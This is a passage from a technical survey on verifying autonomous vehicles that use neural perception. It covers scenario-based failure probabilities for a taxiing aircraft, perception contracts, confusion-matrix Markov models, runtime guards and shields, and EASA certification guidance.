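Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts cannot quantify safety when a network breaks them. If 1% of the estimates fall outside the contract, the proof gives no accident probability. Their method instead measures how often the network makes each kind of error and calculates the probability of failure from these frequencies.

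A single set of frequencies would mix very different conditions. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore divide a run into scenarios, each with one condition and a fixed number of steps. They summarise a scenario by a matrix $A$, which contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state without failure, and a list $b$ of the failure probabilities from each state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

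$$(A_1 A_2,\ \ b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

Suppose a system starts in state 1. The first scenario fails with probability 20%, ends in state 1 with probability 60% and ends in state 2 with probability 20%. If the second scenario fails with probability 20% from state 1 and 10% from state 2, it adds 60% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 14%, so the total probability of failure is 34%.

Each scenario for the taxiing aircraft lasted 20 steps, and the aircraft failed if it strayed too far from the centreline. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

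| First scenario | Second scenario | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed images | Mixed images | 30.7% |

The model with mixed images overestimates the risk tenfold in bright light and underestimates it considerably in the dark. Darkness at the start is worse than darkness at the end, probably because the aircraft enters the second scenario already off-centre. In another example, a simulated racing car failed with a probability of up to 33.8% on four left turns but 6.9% on four right turns.

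Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for scenarios in any order. It needs a condition on the starting probabilities, for example that the aircraft is probably near the centre. If every scenario that starts under this condition fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the runs that survive meet the condition again at the end, then $k$ scenarios fail with probability at most

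$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and ten scenarios, the limit is 9.6%, which is valid but not always tight. The light must stay constant within each scenario, and covering dusk would require images taken at dusk.

The scenario summaries for the aircraft took about 80 seconds to compute. Once they are computed, any sequence of scenarios takes almost no extra time. PRISM, a standard tool, needed 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

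### Weighting errors by risk

A contract divides estimates into allowed and forbidden ones, which is of little help in training a network that cannot avoid all the forbidden ones. For the collision-avoidance camera, Corso and colleagues grade errors instead. For each state $s$ and error $\eta$, they calculate a risk $Q(s,\eta)$, the expected future cost if perception makes this error now and later errors follow an assumed distribution. Since that distribution may be wrong, they can average the cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

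The network then learns to minimise

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\,Q(s,\ \hat s - s),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the risk. Among errors of the same size, this favours the less dangerous direction. Corso and colleagues illustrate it with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push it back, while an estimate of 0 makes the motor do nothing.

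They also collect more training images in states where perception matters most, as measured by

$$w(s) = \max_\eta Q(s,\eta) - Q(s,0).$$

This is the difference in outcome between the worst error and no error. It is close to zero if the pendulum will fall whatever the network outputs, so the method does not waste images on those states.

With the risk term, the average time before the pendulum fell rose from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate test with only 50 training images, choosing the images by $w$ raised the average from 152 to 500. Each figure is an average over five trained networks, and the results without risk weighting varied widely. The method makes dangerous errors rarer but does not bound them. It also calculates $Q$ on a grid of states and errors, which is practical only for systems with few variables.

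### Why network verifiers cannot check a contract

The main objection to perception contracts is that network verifiers cannot check whether a network conforms to one, because conformance depends on the true state and not just on the network's input and output. Mitra and colleagues, who include inventors of perception contracts and of the taxiing assumptions, make this point themselves. Researchers instead test conformance on labelled data, so the final safety claim is only as strong as those tests.

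An older approach has the opposite weakness, because its contract certainly holds but may not be strong enough to make the system safe. This approach groups images into regions where the network behaves predictably and uses a verifier to prove what the network outputs in each region.

A model of the camera removes the obstacle, because it connects images to states. Conformance then becomes

$$p(c(s,e)) \in M(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ in } R \text{ and all permitted } e,$$

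and a verifier can check this one tile at a time. In the earlier example of a tile, the true distances lay between 10 and 10.5 m and the outputs between 9.8 and 10.9 m. A contract that allows estimates from $0.8d$ to $1.1d$ accepts all these outputs for every distance in the tile, so conformance is proved there. A contract with an upper limit of $1.02d$ is not proved, because it allows at most 10.2 m when the true distance is 10 m. As with the earlier proofs, the result holds only for the modelled camera or image generator.

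Defenders of perception contracts claim several benefits even without a camera model. Mitra and colleagues point out that the correctness proof can use decades of work on control systems without neural networks, because the contract takes the network's place. The proof can also cover networks of any size. Labelled data for the conformance test are easy to get in a simulator and can be collected at a higher cost with an instrumented vehicle. Hsieh and colleagues say that a contract people can read also helps explain why a system is safe, and that a map of conformance shows where the network is fragile.

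One practical advantage is that developers who retrain the network only have to repeat the conformance test, because the correctness proof remains valid. But Hsieh and colleagues warn that a conformance rate is not a probability of safety. It depends on how often each state and condition appears in the test, and it counts single images rather than complete runs. The share of complete runs in which every estimate conforms would give a lower limit on the share of safe runs. The true share can be much higher, because many estimates outside the contract do no harm, as in the simulated landings.

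Mitra and colleagues also acknowledge that contracts fitted to data are valid only within a narrow operating domain, and that simulated images may not represent the real domain. A vehicle also cannot check its estimates against $M(s)$ while driving, because the true state $s$ is unknown. It would have to use the contract in reverse to find the states that could have produced an estimate.

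## Probabilistic models of perception errors

Watson and colleagues derived their failure probabilities for bright and dark taxiing from a probabilistic model of the network's errors. Such models usually start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier assigns each label to inputs of each true class.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

In their 2023 case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a model for TaxiNet. They first sorted the network's numerical outputs into five classes for position (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three for heading (straight, left and right). They then compared the network's answers with the labels on 11,108 images. The counts for heading were as follows.

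| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The network does much better when the aircraft points left than when it points right, possibly because of where the camera sits. Dividing each count $C[s,\hat s]$ by its row total estimates the probability of each answer in each true state:

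$$q(\hat s \mid s) = \Pr\big(h(s,e) = \hat s\big) \approx \frac{C[s,\hat s]}{\sum_y C[s,y]}.$$

These probabilities replace both the camera and the network, so the model stays small however large the network is. The controller and the dynamics then determine where each answer takes the aircraft. To find the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, one adds up the probabilities of all the answers that lead there:

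$$\Pr(s' \mid s) = \sum_{\hat s\,:\,f(s,\,g(\hat s)) = s'} q(\hat s \mid s).$$

The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A model checker such as PRISM calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a failure state.

Suppose the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead. The network reports the position as centre with probability 0.842 and the heading as left with probability 0.304. The model treats the two errors as independent, so both reports occur together with probability 0.256, and the controller then steers right to correct a heading error that does not exist. A few rarer combinations also cause a right turn and raise the total to 0.266. The turn leaves the aircraft right of centre and pointing right, where the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, mostly because the network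 reports the heading as left. In the model, a second right turn exceeds the 35-degree limit. This sequence alone has a probability of about 1%.

### Runtime guards and confidence intervals

The case study also tested a runtime guard, which rejects images on which the network is probably wrong. A program learned the guard's rules from 5,554 separate images by comparing the activity of the network's last layers when its answers were correct and when they were incorrect. The rules predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule applied to 755 of these images, and the network was wrong on all 755. If a rule applies during taxiing, the system rejects the image and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

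The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, the share of correct positions rose from 62.4% to 65.8%, and the share of correct headings from 70% to 76%. Păsăreanu and colleagues show the failure probabilities as graphs, but they also publish the model. Working through its transition probabilities gives these approximate values for an aircraft that starts centred and straight:

| Failure | Moves | Without guard | With guard |
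|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 30 | 22% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Turns too far | 30 | 26% | 14% |

A modest gain in accuracy roughly halves the risk over three moves, because a failure requires several errors in a row. The high figures for 30 moves are weak evidence about the real aircraft, because in the model a single wrong turn changes both the position and the heading by a whole class, while a real controller makes many small corrections.

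The percentages in the confusion matrix are estimates too, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability. PRISM analyses a run with the horizon set to 30 in less than 0.1 seconds, but FACT could not analyse more than three moves within two hours. Even for three moves, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reporting a far-right position as left. The data contain only 629 far-right images, so the true rate of that error could be almost 0.5%. Including the missing errors made little difference in the one case where they could compare results with and without them.

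### Object detectors at different distances

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses confusion matrices to calculate how likely a system is to meet its requirements. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* illustrates the method with a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. At each step, the controller chooses a speed based on whether the detector reports a pedestrian, another obstacle or nothing.

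According to the chapter, maximising recall, the usual goal for developers of safety-critical detectors, does not always make the system more likely to meet its requirements. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image has perfect recall but makes the car stop at every empty crossing. Whether higher recall is worth the extra false alarms depends on the controller and the requirement, both of which the Markov chain includes.

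Like overall recall, a single matrix for all distances does not show where the detector fails. Suppose a detector finds 60% of pedestrians at 40 to 50 metres and 99% at 10 to 20 metres. If the test set contains equal numbers of pedestrians in each range, the combined matrix gives about 80%. That figure is too low for a slow car that can wait until 20 metres to brake and too high for a fast one that has to react at 40 metres. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore computes a separate matrix for each range of distances.

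They also change the matrix so that it counts how often the detector correctly reports that at least one pedestrian is present. The car has to stop even if it detects only one pedestrian in a group. If three are waiting and the detector finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all three with probability 0.73 and at least one with probability 0.999. Developers measure the new rate directly from images of groups, so they don't have to assume that detections are independent. With a YOLOv3 detector and street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the two changes gave less pessimistic results for the whole system.

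The analysis assumes that nothing in the scene moves except the car and that the car knows where each detected object is. It also ignores detections where the dataset has no labelled object. This is a weakness when checking a requirement that forbids unnecessary stops, because some of those detections may be false alarms.

### Errors in consecutive frames

A confusion matrix does not record the order of the images, so it cannot show whether errors come in groups. Suppose a network misreads 2% of frames, and the aircraft leaves the runway after two misreadings in a row. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the aircraft is still on the runway after frame $t$ and the network read that frame correctly. Let $b_t$ be the probability that the aircraft is still on the runway but the network misread the frame. If $w$ is the probability of a misreading after a correct frame, and $r$ the probability of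 another misreading after a misreading, then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-w)\,a_t + (1-r)\,b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = w\,a_t,$$

with $a_1 = 0.98$ and $b_1 = 0.02$.

If errors are independent, $w$ and $r$ are both 0.02. The probability $a_t + b_t$ of still being on the runway is then multiplied by about 0.99961 each frame. After 300 frames it is 0.89, so the probability of failure is about 11%.

Now suppose a misreading persists into the next frame with probability 0.5. To keep the overall rate at 2%, new misreadings have to start as often as old ones end:

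$$0.98\,w = 0.02 \times 0.5, \qquad w \approx 0.0102.$$

The factor per frame is now about 0.99492. After 300 frames, the probability that the aircraft is still on the runway is 0.22, so the probability of failure is about 78%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases.

Controllers usually tolerate an isolated error, so assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. If a single error were enough to cause a failure, grouping the errors would reduce the share of runs that fail from 99.8% to 95.4%, as with the error bounds for whole runs.

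The taxiing guard depends on the same assumption. It rejects 17.9% of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images show nearly the same scene in the same light. If each rejection leads to another with probability 0.9, the probability rises to $0.179 \times 0.9^9$, or about 7%. The aircraft would then abort often, which is safer than continuing but may make the system useless.

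### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The error rate for a state is uncertain because the data are limited and the rate can vary within a class. An interval Markov decision process allows for this by giving each transition a range of probabilities. It can also include choices with no assigned probability, such as where the vehicle is within a cell. The model checker searches for the choices and probabilities that make failure most likely.

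In the runway example with independent errors, suppose the data show only that the misreading rate is between 1% and 3%. The probability of failure over 300 frames is then between 2.9% and 23%. This range also covers some dependence between frames, but only if the probability of a misreading stays between 1% and 3% whatever happened in earlier frames. It does not cover a misreading that persists into the next frame with probability 0.5, which is far above the 3% limit.

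Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build such a model for a car that brakes when a detector reports an obstacle ahead. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which guarantees at least the stated confidence if the samples are independent. To be 95% confident about all of ten bins, they need 99.5% confidence for each. If the detector finds the obstacle in all 100 images of a bin, for instance, the interval runs from 94.2% to 100%.

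This interval covers only the average detection rate in the bin, but the rate may be higher at the near end than at the far end. They therefore fit a logistic curve, which rises or falls smoothly between 0 and 1, to the detection rate over all distances. They then widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin. If the curve changes by 5 percentage points, the lower limit in the example falls to 89.2%. Smaller bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

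Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of a safe run lies within the model's bounds at the chosen confidence level if each interval has been widened enough. They do not prove that this condition holds, but they report that it largely held in their tests.

The main test used the detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, with 181,000 images collected from 500 drives at 6 m/s. In a later, separate set of 500 drives, the braking controller started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability.

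| How the model sets the detection rates | Limits contain the measured safety |
|---|---|
| Measured rates only | for no bin size |
| Confidence intervals | for small bins only |
| Confidence interval of the logistic curve | not for small bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | for every bin size |

A model that uses the measured rates without adjustment, as most earlier models do, can therefore be wrong about the whole system even with 181,000 images. The widened limits were correct, but in a similar test with an artificial detector they were very wide for large bins. In that test, 70% of the widening would have been enough.

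The confidence intervals in the CARLA test are probably too narrow because the formula treats the images as independent. Each drive contributed about 360 images, roughly one every 0.6 metres, so a 5-metre bin contains eight or nine images from the same drive.

### Checking the model against new data

A model built from one set of images may not fit the place where the system later operates. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use labelled data from the new environment to calculate how likely the old model is to cover it. They first build an interval model from the original data and compute a lower limit $1-\beta$ on the probability that a run succeeds. The check on new data then adds a confidence $1-\gamma$:

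$$\Pr\big(\Pr(\text{a run in the new environment succeeds}) \ge 1-\beta\big) \ge 1-\gamma.$$

If the new data contradict the model, the limit $1-\beta$ stays the same but the confidence in it falls.

The confidence for a state is the probability that the true error rates lie within the model's intervals, given the new data and a prior that treats all possible error rates as equally likely. Suppose the model allows misreading rates from 1% to 5% in one state. If the network misreads 3 of 100 new images, the confidence is 73%, and if it misreads 10, the confidence is about 1%. The first figure is only 73%, even though 3% is well inside the range, because 100 images are too few to rule out a rate above 5%. A low confidence can therefore mean either that the model is wrong or that there are too few new data.

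In the first test, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using a noisy estimate of the target's position. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. Under the model, the agent's probability of success from the usual starting point was at least 69%. They then collected runs in the original environment and in ten others where the estimates had a constant bias.

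| Environment | Bias in the estimates | Runs that succeeded | Confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, four datasets | 0 | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Changed, smallest bias | 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| Changed, largest bias | 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method separates the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy because Peper and colleagues left out biases between 0 and 2.45, where they could not tell whether the model still covered the environments. A check is most useful in these unclear cases, since no one needs a statistical test for an environment in which half the runs fail.

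The table and the formula also use different measures of confidence. The formula uses the confidence that the model is right about every state at once, whereas the table gives the median of the confidence for each state. The table uses the median because a few states with little data would otherwise bring the confidence close to zero. But up to half the states can fall below the median, and the vehicle may be most likely to fail in those states.

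The other test was Mountain Car, with noisy images and 1,008 tiles. Under the model, a car that starts at position 0.2 at the highest possible speed is guaranteed to reach its goal at 0.45 with a probability of at least 99.9%. The car needs only about four steps from that start, so the proof doesn't cover the rocking back and forth that makes the task difficult. Proofs with conformal bounds have covered the task from its normal starting positions.

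Confidence and safety limits also pull in opposite directions. Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they give the model checker more ways to make the system fail. The size of the tiles can matter even more. In a small comparison on the first task, the guaranteed success probability was 3.6% with tiles of 1 by 1 and almost 100% with tiles of 0.5 by 0.5. (The 69% above also came from tiles of 0.5 by 0.5, so the settings must have differed in some other way.)

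### What the models still assume

All these models need representative data. A confusion matrix has a separate row for each true state, so too many images from the centre of the taxiway will not skew its error rates, but too many taken in sunshine will. Confidence intervals do not correct this, since they account only for the limited number of images. Peper and colleagues' check can reveal the problem, but it needs labelled images from the new conditions.

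The models also assume that dividing the states into classes loses no relevant information. In the taxiing model, an aircraft just inside the far-right class behaves exactly like one about to leave the taxiway. Cleaveland, Peper and their colleagues allow for such differences by letting the model checker select any next cell the vehicle could enter. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote their model of the aircraft's motion by hand and leave confirming it to later simulations.

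Finally, the errors must depend only on the state in the model. The taxiing model violates this condition if glare disturbs the position and heading estimates together. When the aircraft is right of the centre and pointing right, the network reports the position as "centre" 33.9% of the time and the heading as "left" 10.7% of the time. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 3.6% of images, but if they are correlated they could coincide in as many as 10.7%, which would almost triple the risk of a second wrong turn.

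Engineers can reduce this problem by expanding the state to include whatever influences the errors, such as the light or the network's previous estimate. But each new state needs its own data. The taxiing dataset has 398 images from the far left, and splitting them by the previous position estimate would leave about 80 for each of the five possible estimates. The images would also have to come from continuous recordings, since separate photographs have no previous estimate.

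## Operating limits, runtime checks and certification guidance

A moving vehicle cannot check an estimate against its perception contract, because it does not know the true state. But it can use the contract backwards. For an estimate $y$, the inverse of the contract $M$ is the set of states in which $M$ allows that estimate:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{\,s : y \in M(s)\,\}.$$

If the network conforms to the contract, this set always contains the true state $s$. The network produced $y$ in state $s$, so conformance means that $y$ is in $M(s)$, and therefore $s$ is in $M^{-1}(y)$.

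Suppose the contract for a braking car allows distance estimates from $0.8d$ to $1.02d$, where $d$ is the true distance to the obstacle. An estimate of 20 m then means that the obstacle is between 19.6 and 25 m away, and the controller can act as if it were 19.6 m away.

A contract derived only from the safety requirement can have a very wide inverse. For the car that drives at 15 m/s and brakes at an estimated 25.25 m, the contract allows any estimate while the obstacle is more than 23.25 m away, so an estimate of 300 m shows only that the distance is above 23.25 m. That is enough for this controller, but one that follows another car at a fixed distance would need a much smaller set. For use at runtime, researchers therefore fit the inverse to the actual errors of the perception component.

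### Landing on a marker

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to compute such a set for a quadcopter landing on a pad. The perception component was an ordinary program that finds a printed marker, similar to a QR code, in the camera image. A motion-capture system in the room measured the quadcopter's position. Most of the error arose because the images and position measurements were not synchronised, so the program combined an old image with a newer position. At 1 m/s, for example, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts the estimated position of the pad by 5 cm. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors within 5 cm of the pad's position in each horizontal direction and no more than 5 cm above it.

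The network receives the quadcopter's state and the estimate, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that exclude the true position or only just contain it. It also penalises large volumes, since otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by enclosing the whole room. The training data were 5,000 measurements from flights at many positions and speeds.

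If the ellipsoid is at most 10 cm wide in each horizontal direction and 5 cm high, the quadcopter flies to the point directly above its centre, level with its top, and switches off the motors. Every point of such an ellipsoid is close enough to that spot for the landing to succeed, provided the ellipsoid contains the true position. If the ellipsoid is larger, the quadcopter flies towards its centre, stops at its surface and measures again.

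The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials. When it relied on the first estimate instead, it failed in nine of ten. Ten successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that the ellipsoid misses the true position. One term of this limit is

$$\frac{12\,L}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}},$$

where $p$ is the number of network parameters, $N$ the number of measurements, $\alpha$ a training setting, and $L$ a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the result. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 measurements, the term is about $18L/\alpha$. A limit above 1 is useless for a probability, so $L/\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.06, which is unlikely. The test flights are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

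In those flights, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. The paper gives about 300 measurements per test, but one miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the figure probably comes from more data. Sun and colleagues then made the images older by letting the camera software store more of them in a buffer. As the buffer grew from one image to five, the miss rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%.

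Even with the original buffer, the 0.19% miss rate is an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after a measurement produces a small ellipsoid. If most misses occur among small ellipsoids, landings fail more than 0.19% of the time. The procedure may also never finish, because a new measurement is not necessarily more accurate than the last.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

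Miao and colleagues use an inverse contract to correct the estimates in a simulated cruise-control system, which has to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. They train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, to work back from an estimate to the state. Each query gives a slightly different answer, and many answers together approximate $M^{-1}(y)$. The correction picks the riskiest of these states and gives the controller the values that a perfect observer would report there:

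$$\hat s = \arg\max_{s\,\in\,M^{-1}(y)\,\cap\,R} J(s), \qquad u = g(h^*(\hat s)).$$

The risk $J$ grows as the car nears the lane edge or the car ahead. The set $R$ is the invariant set that the controller preserves when the observer is perfect.

They prove that the corrected system never leaves $R$ if two conditions hold. First, the set of possible states must always contain the true one. Second, if a command keeps the system in $R$ when it starts from a risky state, the same command must also keep it in $R$ when it starts from any less risky state. Braking meets the second condition, since braking hard enough for an obstacle at 20 m is also enough for one at 25 m. Lane keeping may not meet it, because a car near the right edge has to steer left, and the same command could take a car near the left edge out of its lane.

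The tests combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With a perfect observer, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks YOLOv8 and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The other five kinds of weather were deliberately extreme, with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and kept the other nine scenarios safe.

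| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Of these, safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (aims at a point ahead on the path) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (uses the heading and the distance from the path) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues found in the logs of the 12 failures that the true state was sometimes outside the learned set, so the proof did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The controller evidently matters too, because the kinematic controller was safe on the same tracks in the same weather. It may have had more margin when the set missed the true state, or it may have kept the car in states that the set did contain.

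The 33 corrected runs took an average of 2.8% longer than runs with a perfect observer (range 1.0% to 5.2%). The uncorrected runs cannot be compared this way because they ended in a collision or outside the lane.

### Shields that block every command

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues blocks every command that is unsafe in any state in the network's set of possible states. To decide which commands are unsafe, they assume perfect perception and calculate, for each state and command, the lowest achievable probability of failure over the next few steps. A command counts as safe in a state if this probability is at most $\lambda$.

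Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit for perfect perception. If the system starts safely and always has at least one allowed command, the probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest value tested, the limit for 30 steps is 96%. Lowering it to 5% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0017. A similar proof for imperfect perception is left to future work.

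Sometimes no command is acceptable in every possible state. An aircraft pointing left at the left edge of the taxiway has to turn right, and one pointing right at the right edge has to turn left. If the set of possible states includes both, the shield blocks every command and the aircraft cannot proceed.

In the simulated taxiing task, larger sets reduced failures but made the aircraft get stuck more often. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft was more likely to complete its run than with single estimates. At 99% and 99.5%, it was less likely than with single estimates to complete its run, because it usually got stuck. A model checker calculated these probabilities using the measured frequency of each set.

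A stuck system needs a fallback, such as taking another image, stopping or calling a human operator. An aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway but not when it is about to land.

### Declaring the operating domain

All these methods assume that the vehicle stays within its operating domain. Engineers can declare the domain as a list of conditions, such as obstacle distances up to 60 m, speeds up to 15 m/s, and dry roads in daylight. Some declarations are simpler. For example, Burgio and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves on motorways but require the driver to take over at the exit.

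Separate ranges are easy to read but may poorly match the conditions the network can handle safely. For the landing aircraft described earlier, some dim conditions were acceptable only at certain sun angles, so a list of separate ranges would either exclude them or admit unsafe combinations. A list also covers only the conditions its writers think of, and few people would include the size of the camera's buffer.

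A vehicle can check some conditions with other instruments. A clock and a satellite receiver are enough to calculate the height of the sun, a rain sensor detects rain, and time stamps show how old an image is. The state is harder to check. If the domain ends at 60 m, the vehicle has only its own estimate to decide whether an obstacle is 55 or 65 m away. It could use the inverse contract and continue only if every possible state lies inside the domain. But the inverse contract is valid only inside the domain, so this check can warn that the vehicle is near the boundary but may fail once the vehicle has crossed it.

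### What an out-of-domain detector can guarantee

No dedicated instrument measures glare or worn paint. For such conditions, engineers can use an out-of-domain detector, a program that scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can limit false alarms. If the threshold is the 990th smallest of 999 scores from images inside the domain, a new image from the same source causes an alarm with a probability of at most 1%. At 20 frames per second, this still permits an average of one false alarm every five seconds.

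No such calculation bounds the rate of missed alarms, because the calibration images include nothing from outside the domain. A program that ignores the image and raises an alarm in a random 1% of frames has the same false-alarm guarantee, but it misses 99% of the images from outside the domain. Engineers can measure the miss rate on images of snow, but the result doesn't apply to smoke or a cracked lens.

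The detector's miss rate determines how often the vehicle relies on an invalid error bound. Suppose the vehicle spends 2% of its time outside the domain. To show that it relies on an invalid bound at most 0.1% of the time, engineers have to show that the detector catches at least 95% of out-of-domain frames.

A detector that looks only at single images cannot detect every departure. The quadcopter's delayed images were ordinary pictures of the landing pad, but the ellipsoids computed from them were wrong up to 11% of the time. The network also does not necessarily err on unusual images. The runtime guard for the taxiing aircraft avoids this problem by predicting errors directly, but its rules come from recorded images and may not hold in new conditions.

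A few runtime checks come with a proof, such as Tiler's test of whether some permitted state could have produced the image. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe another for classifiers. A program groups the labelled data into clusters that each have a single label. A verifier then finds a radius around each cluster's centre within which the network's answer cannot change. At runtime, the system measures the distance from each new input to these centres. If the input is within a verified radius, the network's answer is stable.

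As with other robustness proofs, the stable answer may still be wrong for the scene. The regions may also be too small for camera images, in which case the guard would reject most images.

Burgio and colleagues recommend monitoring the assumptions of every component while the vehicle drives. Standard monitors need definite facts, but a perception component supplies uncertain information, such as a prediction that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes. Some monitors can handle uncertainty, but Burgio and colleagues consider their practical use an open research question.

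### Assumptions that researchers test and assumptions they only state

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They define an assumption as a condition under which a property proved for a model also holds for the real machine.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin gave each assumption one or more labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concern the model and only 8.5% concern sensing and perception. The rest are split almost equally between outside influences, such as other vehicles, and physical matters, such as the starting state. Safety guarantees rely on perception assumptions less often than performance guarantees do. The researchers suggest that many papers assume accurate sensing without stating it.

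The 8.5% may be too low. Some perception assumptions may have been counted under the broad label for model abstractions, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample probably contains too few papers on perception. The survey also counts stated assumptions whether or not anyone tested them. The perception studies described in earlier sections differ widely in how much they tested theirs.

| Assumption | Possible test | What researchers did |
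|---|---|---|
| Estimates stay inside the contract | Compare estimates with labels | Tested on samples |
| Calibration images represent later ones | Collect labelled images in the new conditions | Tested for the satellite, where it failed |
| The error changes gradually between states | Take dense samples | Sampled, with two constants assumed |
| Position and heading errors are independent | Count how often they coincide | Stated for the taxiing aircraft |
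| The camera formula covers every real image | Compare it with photographs | Stated for the road scene |

Some assumptions are easy to monitor in operation. The survey cites a safety proof that allows at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements to be missing, which a vehicle can check by counting the missing measurements. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin want more papers to state such conditions, including limits on noise and delay and a minimum detection rate for important objects. They also recommend showing how the guarantee changes as these conditions loosen.

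### Guidance for aviation

Developers of ordinary aircraft software have to connect every function to a documented requirement and show through tests that the software meets it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, certifying a trained model requires developers to establish the model's limits, find the situations in which its confidence drops, and show that these limits do not create unacceptable risks, besides showing high accuracy.

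The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance in stages. Issue 2 of its concept paper covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. A proposed Issue 3, released for comment, explores Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

The concept paper asks developers to define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, and verify that the trained model is stable and robust. The system also has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain. Formal methods are one possible source of evidence for stability and robustness.

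EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined this use of formal methods in a 2023 joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, using the example of a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from sensor data. Engineers can state useful requirements for such a network in terms of its inputs, for instance that more wear must never lead to a longer estimated life. Nobody has comparable requirements for the pixels of a camera image, so the example avoids the main difficulty of verifying perception.

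EASA is still preparing its binding rules. Its terms of reference base the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper. The agency published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) that the agency was moving towards these field-specific requirements.

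The EU AI Act adds few direct duties for civil aviation and motor vehicles. It mostly relies on each sector's own laws to include requirements for AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

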